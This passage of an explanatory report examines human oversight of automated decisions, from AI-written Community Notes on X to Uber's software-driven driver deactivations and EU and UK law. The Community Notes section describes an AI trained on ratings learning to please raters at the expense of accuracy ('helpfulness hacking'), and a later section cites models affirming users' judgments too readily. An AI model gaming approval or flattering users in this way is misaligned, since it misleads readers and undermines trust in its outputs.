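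Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public. They had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each new version needs its own ratings, and only 41% of those who rated the first version returned to rate the second. About 5% of suggestions objected to the use of AI. The notes may also have dealt with harder posts, since three-quarters of those posts had no other proposed note. Even so, asking raters to do more work when there are already too few of them can reduce the number of notes shown.

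### Whether the raters can keep up

DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of all notes remain undecided. This share has been fairly stable for three years, so AI did not create the problem, but the number of undecided notes is growing because the total number of notes is growing.

X's team replies that AI can use raters' attention more efficiently. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of published notes with 22% of the ratings, or about a quarter as many ratings per published note as other writers needed. The R Street Institute found that AI writers used 304 ratings per published note, compared with 908 for human writers.

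The Community Writer achieves this partly by predicting what the raters will decide. It produced about 240,000 drafts in June but submitted only about 40,000, so software rejected five out of six before any volunteer saw them. It also deletes submitted notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This spares volunteers a lot of pointless work, but they can't get a good note shown if the software wrongly predicts that they will reject it. They can still write their own if they notice the post.

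Another option is to change the publication rule. Laprevotte examined undecided notes that failed only the main score threshold and found that 34% had ratings that were good enough but too few. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day.

Laprevotte's alternative compares a new note with earlier decisions on eight measures, four for each political side. The four are support, opposition, the number of raters and the number with strong views. The new note must do at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X has already published, and no rejected note may do at least as well as the new note on all eight. The new note also needs a minimum level of total support, and must still pass if one more strongly negative rating arrives.

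In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule would have added 35,945 to those X published. When both rules published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen raters, and 85.8% of their clear verdicts on the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for X's published notes overall. The new rule would also make it easier for coordinated accounts to get notes published. Five such accounts could succeed with 17.7% of their target notes, up from 4.0% under X's rule. However, a single account could suppress far fewer notes than under X's rule.

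### Persuasive notes and unpopular facts

An AI trained on Community Notes ratings could learn to please people at the expense of accuracy, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking". The risk already applies to the Community Writer, which includes a version of Grok trained on what people previously found helpful. Requiring agreement across political lines makes partisan flattery less likely to succeed, but a false claim in a calm tone could still convince both sides. An AI that argues against each note might help raters notice such claims, if they have time to read the argument.

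The requirement can also keep accurate notes hidden. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed it, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed. A study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the midterm elections had gone without a correction, according to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, October 2026).

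Defenders of the rule can reply that a correction would do little good if one side saw it as propaganda, and that refusing to publish partisan notes makes the published ones credible. This is reasonable, but a reader who sees no note can't tell whether the post is true, nobody has checked it, or the raters disagreed. Adding more AI writers won't solve this, because cases like the Los Angeles one lack agreement among raters.

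### A company that writes notes and sets the rules

Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from X. But in September 2026, according to DiResta, six accounts run by X wrote over 90% of AI notes and 55% of all notes that raters found helpful. X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while an outside developer has to pay.

Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers and is subject to the same entry tests and quotas. Its code is public, and its notes need the same approval from volunteers. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told Indicator that people clearly value AI notes. The shared rules and public code make it unlikely that X can publish whatever it wants, but X still influences which posts get a note and which notes volunteers can choose from.

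X also sets the publication threshold and the quotas, and decides who may rate. Professional fact-checkers in a study by Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, thought Community Notes promising but criticised its opaque governance. Publishing the code and ratings does not fully answer this criticism, because people can understand a rule without having any say in it. Laprevotte could use X's data to test a different rule on hundreds of thousands of notes, but neither Laprevotte nor the volunteers can put it into effect without X.

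## Uber's driver deactivations and the legal test of meaningful involvement

X chose to let volunteers decide which notes appear, but data protection law in Europe may require companies to involve a person when software makes a decision that seriously affects someone, such as cutting off their income. Drivers, courts and regulators have argued with the ride-hailing company Uber for years about whether its staff took part in such decisions, and whether what they did was enough.

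### How software deactivated drivers

Uber drivers find passengers through an app, so a driver whose account is blocked earns nothing from Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' driving and passenger ratings, and could block their accounts. The table compares the findings of the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), with Uber's version of events. It is based mainly on a Reuters report by Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

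| Reason | What the AP found | Uber's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them | Software suspended the account temporarily | Suspensions were usually short, and Uber made none permanent without human review |
| Low passenger ratings | Software suspended the account, and sometimes deactivated it permanently if ratings stayed low | Uber never automated permanent deactivation |

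Suppose a driver takes a longer route because the police have closed a road, and the software flags the expensive detour as possible fraud. Someone at Uber could check the traffic reports or ask the driver. Doing this before the suspension would spare the driver any loss, whereas doing it two days later may restore the account but not the two days' income.

In 2020 the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme took the complaints of 171 drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the complaint, which the group expanded in 2021, covered the information drivers received and transfers of their data outside the EU as well as the deactivations. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing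 to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for the transfers, and then turned to the deactivations.

### Human review as a "symbolic act"

Other drivers had meanwhile sued Uber in Amsterdam. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists four of them in the case that later reached the appeal court. Uber had told them it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. They lost a significant part of their income and had no personal contact about the decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Uber also told them the decision was final.

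Uber argued that specially trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts. A lower court accepted in March 2021 that people had been involved. A month later, in a separate case, the court ordered Uber to reinstate several British drivers because software alone had dismissed them, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But the court issued a default judgment because Uber had not defended the claim, so the ruling is weak evidence of how the reviews worked.

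On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion from the lower court in the four drivers' case. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions, records that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. Both courts considered a process that involved people, but the appeal court asked what those people had contributed. The lack of contact with the drivers matters because a reviewer who has not heard a driver's explanation may have little more information than the software about why a trip looked suspicious.

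The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain its decisions well enough for the drivers to challenge them. Uber had to disclose which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each carried, and could not refuse by citing trade secrets. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers. ADCU, a drivers' union that supported the case, put the resulting penalties at €584,000.

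### The fine of €824,990,000

The AP adopted its decision on the French complaint on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. The regulator found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

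The fine is the second largest under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), after the €1.2 billion fine Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that it is about 46% of the maximum Uber faced. The maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover, or €1.78 billion based on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion.

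Uber calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that the decisions affected few drivers. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out drivers the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost income. The AP has not published a total either. Uber also says it ended the practices years ago, and that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

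Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final judgment. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) expects courts and regulators to look to the appeal for guidance on when a human review is real, but the appeal may not provide it. In the 2023 case, people had done something and the court had to decide whether it was enough. Here the AP found, in the CNIL's words, a "complete absence of human intervention". If the judges agree, they won't need to say how much involvement would have been sufficient. The appeal will be more informative if Uber can show that its staff did review the permanent deactivations.

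### What Article 22 prohibits

The AP applied Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if three things are true:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision is "based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting their behaviour.
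- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

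Ending someone's access to paid work is clearly significant. Short suspensions are harder to judge, since an afternoon without the app may hardly matter to a student who drives at weekends but could leave a full-time driver unable to pay the rent. The AP treated temporary suspensions as significant because they stopped drivers from earning. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, also said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". On this view, a quick appeal afterwards is not a substitute for human review beforehand.

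The most contested word in Article 22 is "solely". In guidance they endorsed in 2018, European data protection authorities required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every deactivation. The Amsterdam appeal court expressed much the same idea with the phrase "symbolic act".

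A company can make an automated decision even if its software only produces a score that somebody else uses. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sold the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for details of her score, and SCHUFA replied that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low.

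Under this judgment, adding a person at the end of a process may not take it outside Article 22. If a loan officer refuses practically everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, the prediction may legally count as the decision, even though every refusal goes through the officer. Baum and Laux would still place that officer in the loop, but they treat the legal meaning of "decision" as a separate question that their taxonomy can help frame but not settle.

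It is less clear how to prove that a person relies too heavily on a score. As with a coding agent's permission prompts, a high rate of agreement is a reason to investigate but does not prove that nobody was thinking. Better evidence would include how long officers spend on a file, what they look at besides the score, and whether they notice when the score is wrong.

### How the UK rewrote the rule

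The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. European courts and regulators had to infer this test from the word "solely", but the UK now has it in statute. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying what does and doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

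The Act also changed what happens when nobody is meaningfully involved. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone. The main exception is for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, which remain subject to strict conditions. For the rest, the organisation has to provide four safeguards. It must

- give the person information about the decision
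- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it.

Under these rules, Uber's software could probably suspend a driver for a suspicious detour without anyone reviewing the case first. The driver would have a right to learn about the automated decision and to have a person intervene afterwards. In the EU, the same suspension would be unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The UK rules make it easier for a company to act quickly against fraud, but an innocent driver has to notice the mistake, complain and wait without income.

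The change may also give organisations a reason to describe their software as merely supporting human decisions, whether or not it does, because the four safeguards do not apply when a decision has meaningful human involvement.

The same section of the Act sets a much weaker standard for the intelligence services than for other organisations, for which the law requires meaningful involvement in the actual decision. An intelligence service's decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who is on the loop, in Baum and Laux's terms, would apparently be enough to meet this standard, even if they could have stepped in but never looked at the file.

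### What the regulator asks of a reviewer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, published new draft guidance on these rules on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. In June, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presented the guidance as a draft, so the details may change. The previous version was to remain available until the new one was final.

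According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, the draft says human involvement has to be active rather than token. The reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count, because designers finish their work before any real decision and so cannot directly influence a particular one. The ICO's older guidance on AI adds that reviewers need the authority to go against a recommendation, and should consider all the available data and other relevant factors. The table applies these requirements to the driver who took a detour.

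| Requirement | What it means | For the driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | The reviewer takes part in making the decision, not only in designing the system or handling complaints | Someone looks at the trip before Uber suspends the account |
| Authority | The reviewer can reject the software's recommendation | The reviewer can clear the driver |
| Information | The reviewer can consider more than the software's output | The reviewer sees the route and traffic reports, and can ask the driver what happened |
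| Competence | The reviewer understands what the software does and where it fails | The reviewer knows that road closures can look like fraud |

These requirements overlap with two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, causal power and epistemic access. The other two, self-control and fitting intentions, are harder for a regulator to check from documents. A reviewer may have good training and full authority but also a target of 240 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. The company's policy and the reviewer's job description could still look adequate.

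The rule about designers conflicts with some of the more promising ideas about control, such as the limits that Article 36's commander sets before launch and the rules that Lai and colleagues' participants wrote. Setting limits and rules in advance can prevent many mistakes, but under the ICO's draft, it would not make a decision any less automated. I think the ICO is right to distinguish this from human involvement in a decision, because a wrongly suspended driver still needs a person who can look at what happened on that trip, however well the limits are designed.

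The draft does not cover systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as a machine that accepts some types of payment card and declines others. This exclusion is sensible for payment cards, but the boundary could be difficult to draw. A human also sets the rule when a company deactivates every driver whose average rating falls below a certain number, and that rule can take away a driver's income. It would be strange if a company could avoid the safeguards by replacing a complicated model with a crude threshold.

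In the draft, the ICO recognises that the same decision can affect people differently. Freezing a bank account, for example, might be a minor nuisance for one customer and a serious problem for another. Unless an organisation can reliably tell such people apart, the ICO encourages it to apply the safeguards to everyone. A ride-hailing company that followed this advice would offer safeguards for short suspensions too.

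### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO published the draft with a report on recruitment, where software may score applications or assess candidates in online tests. The report drew on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, research on public opinion, and the ICO's earlier audits of companies that make recruitment tools.

Many of the employers said that their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful involvement and that the tools were in effect deciding what happened to candidates. For example, if software ranks 1,000 applications and a manager reads only the top 50 before choosing whom to hire, the software has rejected the other 950. Those employers may owe candidates safeguards without realising it.

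In the report, the ICO also asks employers to tell candidates when they use automation, how accurate it is and how to challenge the result. A general statement with a link to the software company's privacy policy is not enough. The ICO accepts that too much detail could help candidates game the system. It thinks employers may not be doing enough to monitor fairness and bias, though it found some good practices. Some employers showed hiring managers only the relevant information about a candidate, and some offered a telephone interview to disabled people who could not use the automated method.

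The employers took part voluntarily, so the report can't show how common these problems are. Employers with something to hide may have been less willing to talk to a regulator, so the problems could be worse than the report suggests. The report is more convincing as evidence that employers can be wrong about their own systems.

This makes other figures harder to interpret. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The assessment suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement, so organisations class them as "decision support". But the recruitment report found that employers often used such labels wrongly, so the true figure is probably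 higher. The assessment also cites another survey, again based on organisations' own descriptions, in which 84% of those that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs and 67% said they checked them significantly.

The public apparently wants human involvement to be more than nominal. In a government survey, 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human input.

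### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks instead

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that employers use to hire people, manage them or end their contracts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

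Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. After the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, the EU's legislators settled on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. So nobody knows yet how regulators or courts will decide whether oversight is effective.

| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK rules since February 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
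| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Significant decisions about people, based solely on automated processing | The same, if no human is meaningfully involved | High-risk AI systems, including many that only advise |
| What it does | Prohibits such decisions, with exceptions | Allows most of them, with safeguards | Requires that people can oversee the system effectively |
| What it offers a suspended driver | A human decision in the first place, unless an exception applies | A human review on request | An overseer who may catch the mistake, but no right to a review |

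Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22. The wording of Article 22 requires only that a person be part of the decision. Someone who signs every deactivation without reading it meets that requirement, because nothing happens without the signature, but doesn't protect drivers. Article 14 requires that a person be able to notice problems and intervene. That person can be on the loop, overseeing the system without approving every decision. A small team with good data might notice that fraud alerts double whenever a city closes a main road, and change the system for every driver. Someone who reviews alerts one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

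This argument is a convincing criticism of signatures, but a less convincing comparison of how the two laws work in practice. Courts and regulators have long read more into Article 22 than its wording demands, and the reviewers in the 2023 case failed because their part was symbolic. The two articles also protect people in different ways. The overseers in the example might improve the system within a week, but that wouldn't help a driver the software had already suspended. Effective oversight under Article 14 wouldn't make the suspension lawful under Article 22 either, because the software would still have decided that driver's case alone. A company in the EU may therefore have to satisfy both articles.

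A newer EU law that covers drivers and couriers, the Platform Work Directive, combines the two approaches. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It also requires platforms to appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee automated systems and override their decisions, and it protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This protection is especially useful because someone who fears losing their job for overriding the software has no real authority to do it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and IO+ reported in August that they were still doing so.

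### When oversight rules protect the wrong party

Ben Green disputes the assumption behind all these laws, that the right person, in the right conditions, can make automated decisions safer. His experiments with Yiling Chen found that people made poor use of risk scores. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. The policies can then do harm, because they let a government justify a flawed or controversial tool by pointing to the person who checks it instead of defending the tool itself.

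Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject the plan.

A company like Uber could run a version of this test by giving its reviewers 100 old fraud alerts that it had since investigated thoroughly, including 20 that proved false. If the reviewers cleared only three of the 20 innocent drivers, Uber would know before it suspended anyone that its human review offered little protection. This would be a much better test than asking whether the reviewers had been trained.

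Green may be too pessimistic about human ability, though. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County and Colorado, who had time and information of their own, seem to have used risk scores well. Under Green's proposal, an agency could present this kind of evidence. But good evidence about oversight usually comes from using a tool with real people, which an agency can't do if it needs the evidence first. A limited trial, such as the one in Colorado, could get around this problem.

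The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned about what happens to the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes its title from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

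Requiring human review could create more of these positions. If an Uber reviewer with two minutes per case confirmed a false accusation of fraud, the company could truthfully say an employee made the decision. On Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility, blaming that employee would be unfair.

The law offers a partial answer by holding organisations responsible. The AP fined Uber, not its staff, and a public authority in the UK remains legally responsible for a decision its official makes with the help of AI. An employer can still blame the official internally, but it can't avoid liability just by naming the person who approved the decision. Better evidence about a reviewer's working conditions also makes it harder to blame a bad system's failures on one person.

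### The official who signs

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points to a gap in the UK's new rules. The four safeguards apply only when software decides alone, so they do not cover decisions in which an official is meaningfully involved, even if an AI recommendation strongly influences the result. A person may therefore have fewer specific rights if an official stops their benefits on an AI's advice than if software stops them automatically, although the advice could be just as wrong.

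Huq looks for a remedy in an older part of English law. In the 1976 *Tameside* case, the education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. The council wanted to keep the grammar schools, but the minister doubted that it could select pupils before the next school year because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords found the order unlawful because the minister had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help. Public authorities therefore have a duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need.

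Huq argues that this duty should cover the AI as well as the facts of the case. An official who relies heavily on a fraud score would need to know something about whether the tool is suitable and how reliable it is. The more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more it should find out. This would address a weakness of many human reviews, in which the official can check whether the name and address are right but does not know how often the tool flags innocent people.

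The duty is limited, however, because the authority mainly decides for itself how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Huq cites the legal scholar Paul Craig, who questions whether this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq replies that it can be, because an authority that depends on a tool may need to know how reliable the tool is to make a rational decision. English courts may not accept this argument. Even if they do, the person affected has to bring a case, and the duty applies to public authorities, not to companies like Uber.

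### The people around the reviewer

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that human oversight is an unreliable safeguard but finds the usual explanation too narrow. Laws such as the AI Act focus on the relationship between a system and the person who oversees it. Banks argues that oversight depends at least as much on relationships between people, because professionals develop their expertise by working with others.

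An AI's precise score or fluent text can make an answer look certain, so colleagues may stop asking each other for advice. Language models may make this worse by agreeing too readily. Banks cites a study in which leading models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did. A reviewer who discusses a doubtful fraud alert with a colleague may hear an objection they wouldn't get from the alert or a chatbot.

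The reviewers who use a system know which alerts turn out to be false, and the developers who build it know how the software produces them. If they seldom talk, reviewers will keep correcting the same mistake or stop noticing it. Banks describes professionals who help to select and repair data, monitor models with technologists and adapt the tools to their profession's values.

Banks offers a theory and some supporting research but doesn't test whether better relationships reduce harm. The theory fits several of the cases in which people seemed to work well with AI, such as the Swedish screening trial, which used consensus meetings, and Colorado's child-protection teams. But working together may also lead people to share a mistake, and a company could present regular meetings as evidence of good oversight as easily as it presents a signature.

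The theory partly answers Green. If oversight fails because an isolated person has to judge a system they can't question, better conditions around that person could help, and an agency could test whether they do. Good working relationships are harder to require by law than a review, though the law can at least require contact. Banks also includes the relationship between the professional and the person affected by the decision, which was missing when Uber deactivated the four drivers in the 2023 case. A short phone call to the driver who took a detour might have been enough to learn that the police had closed the road.
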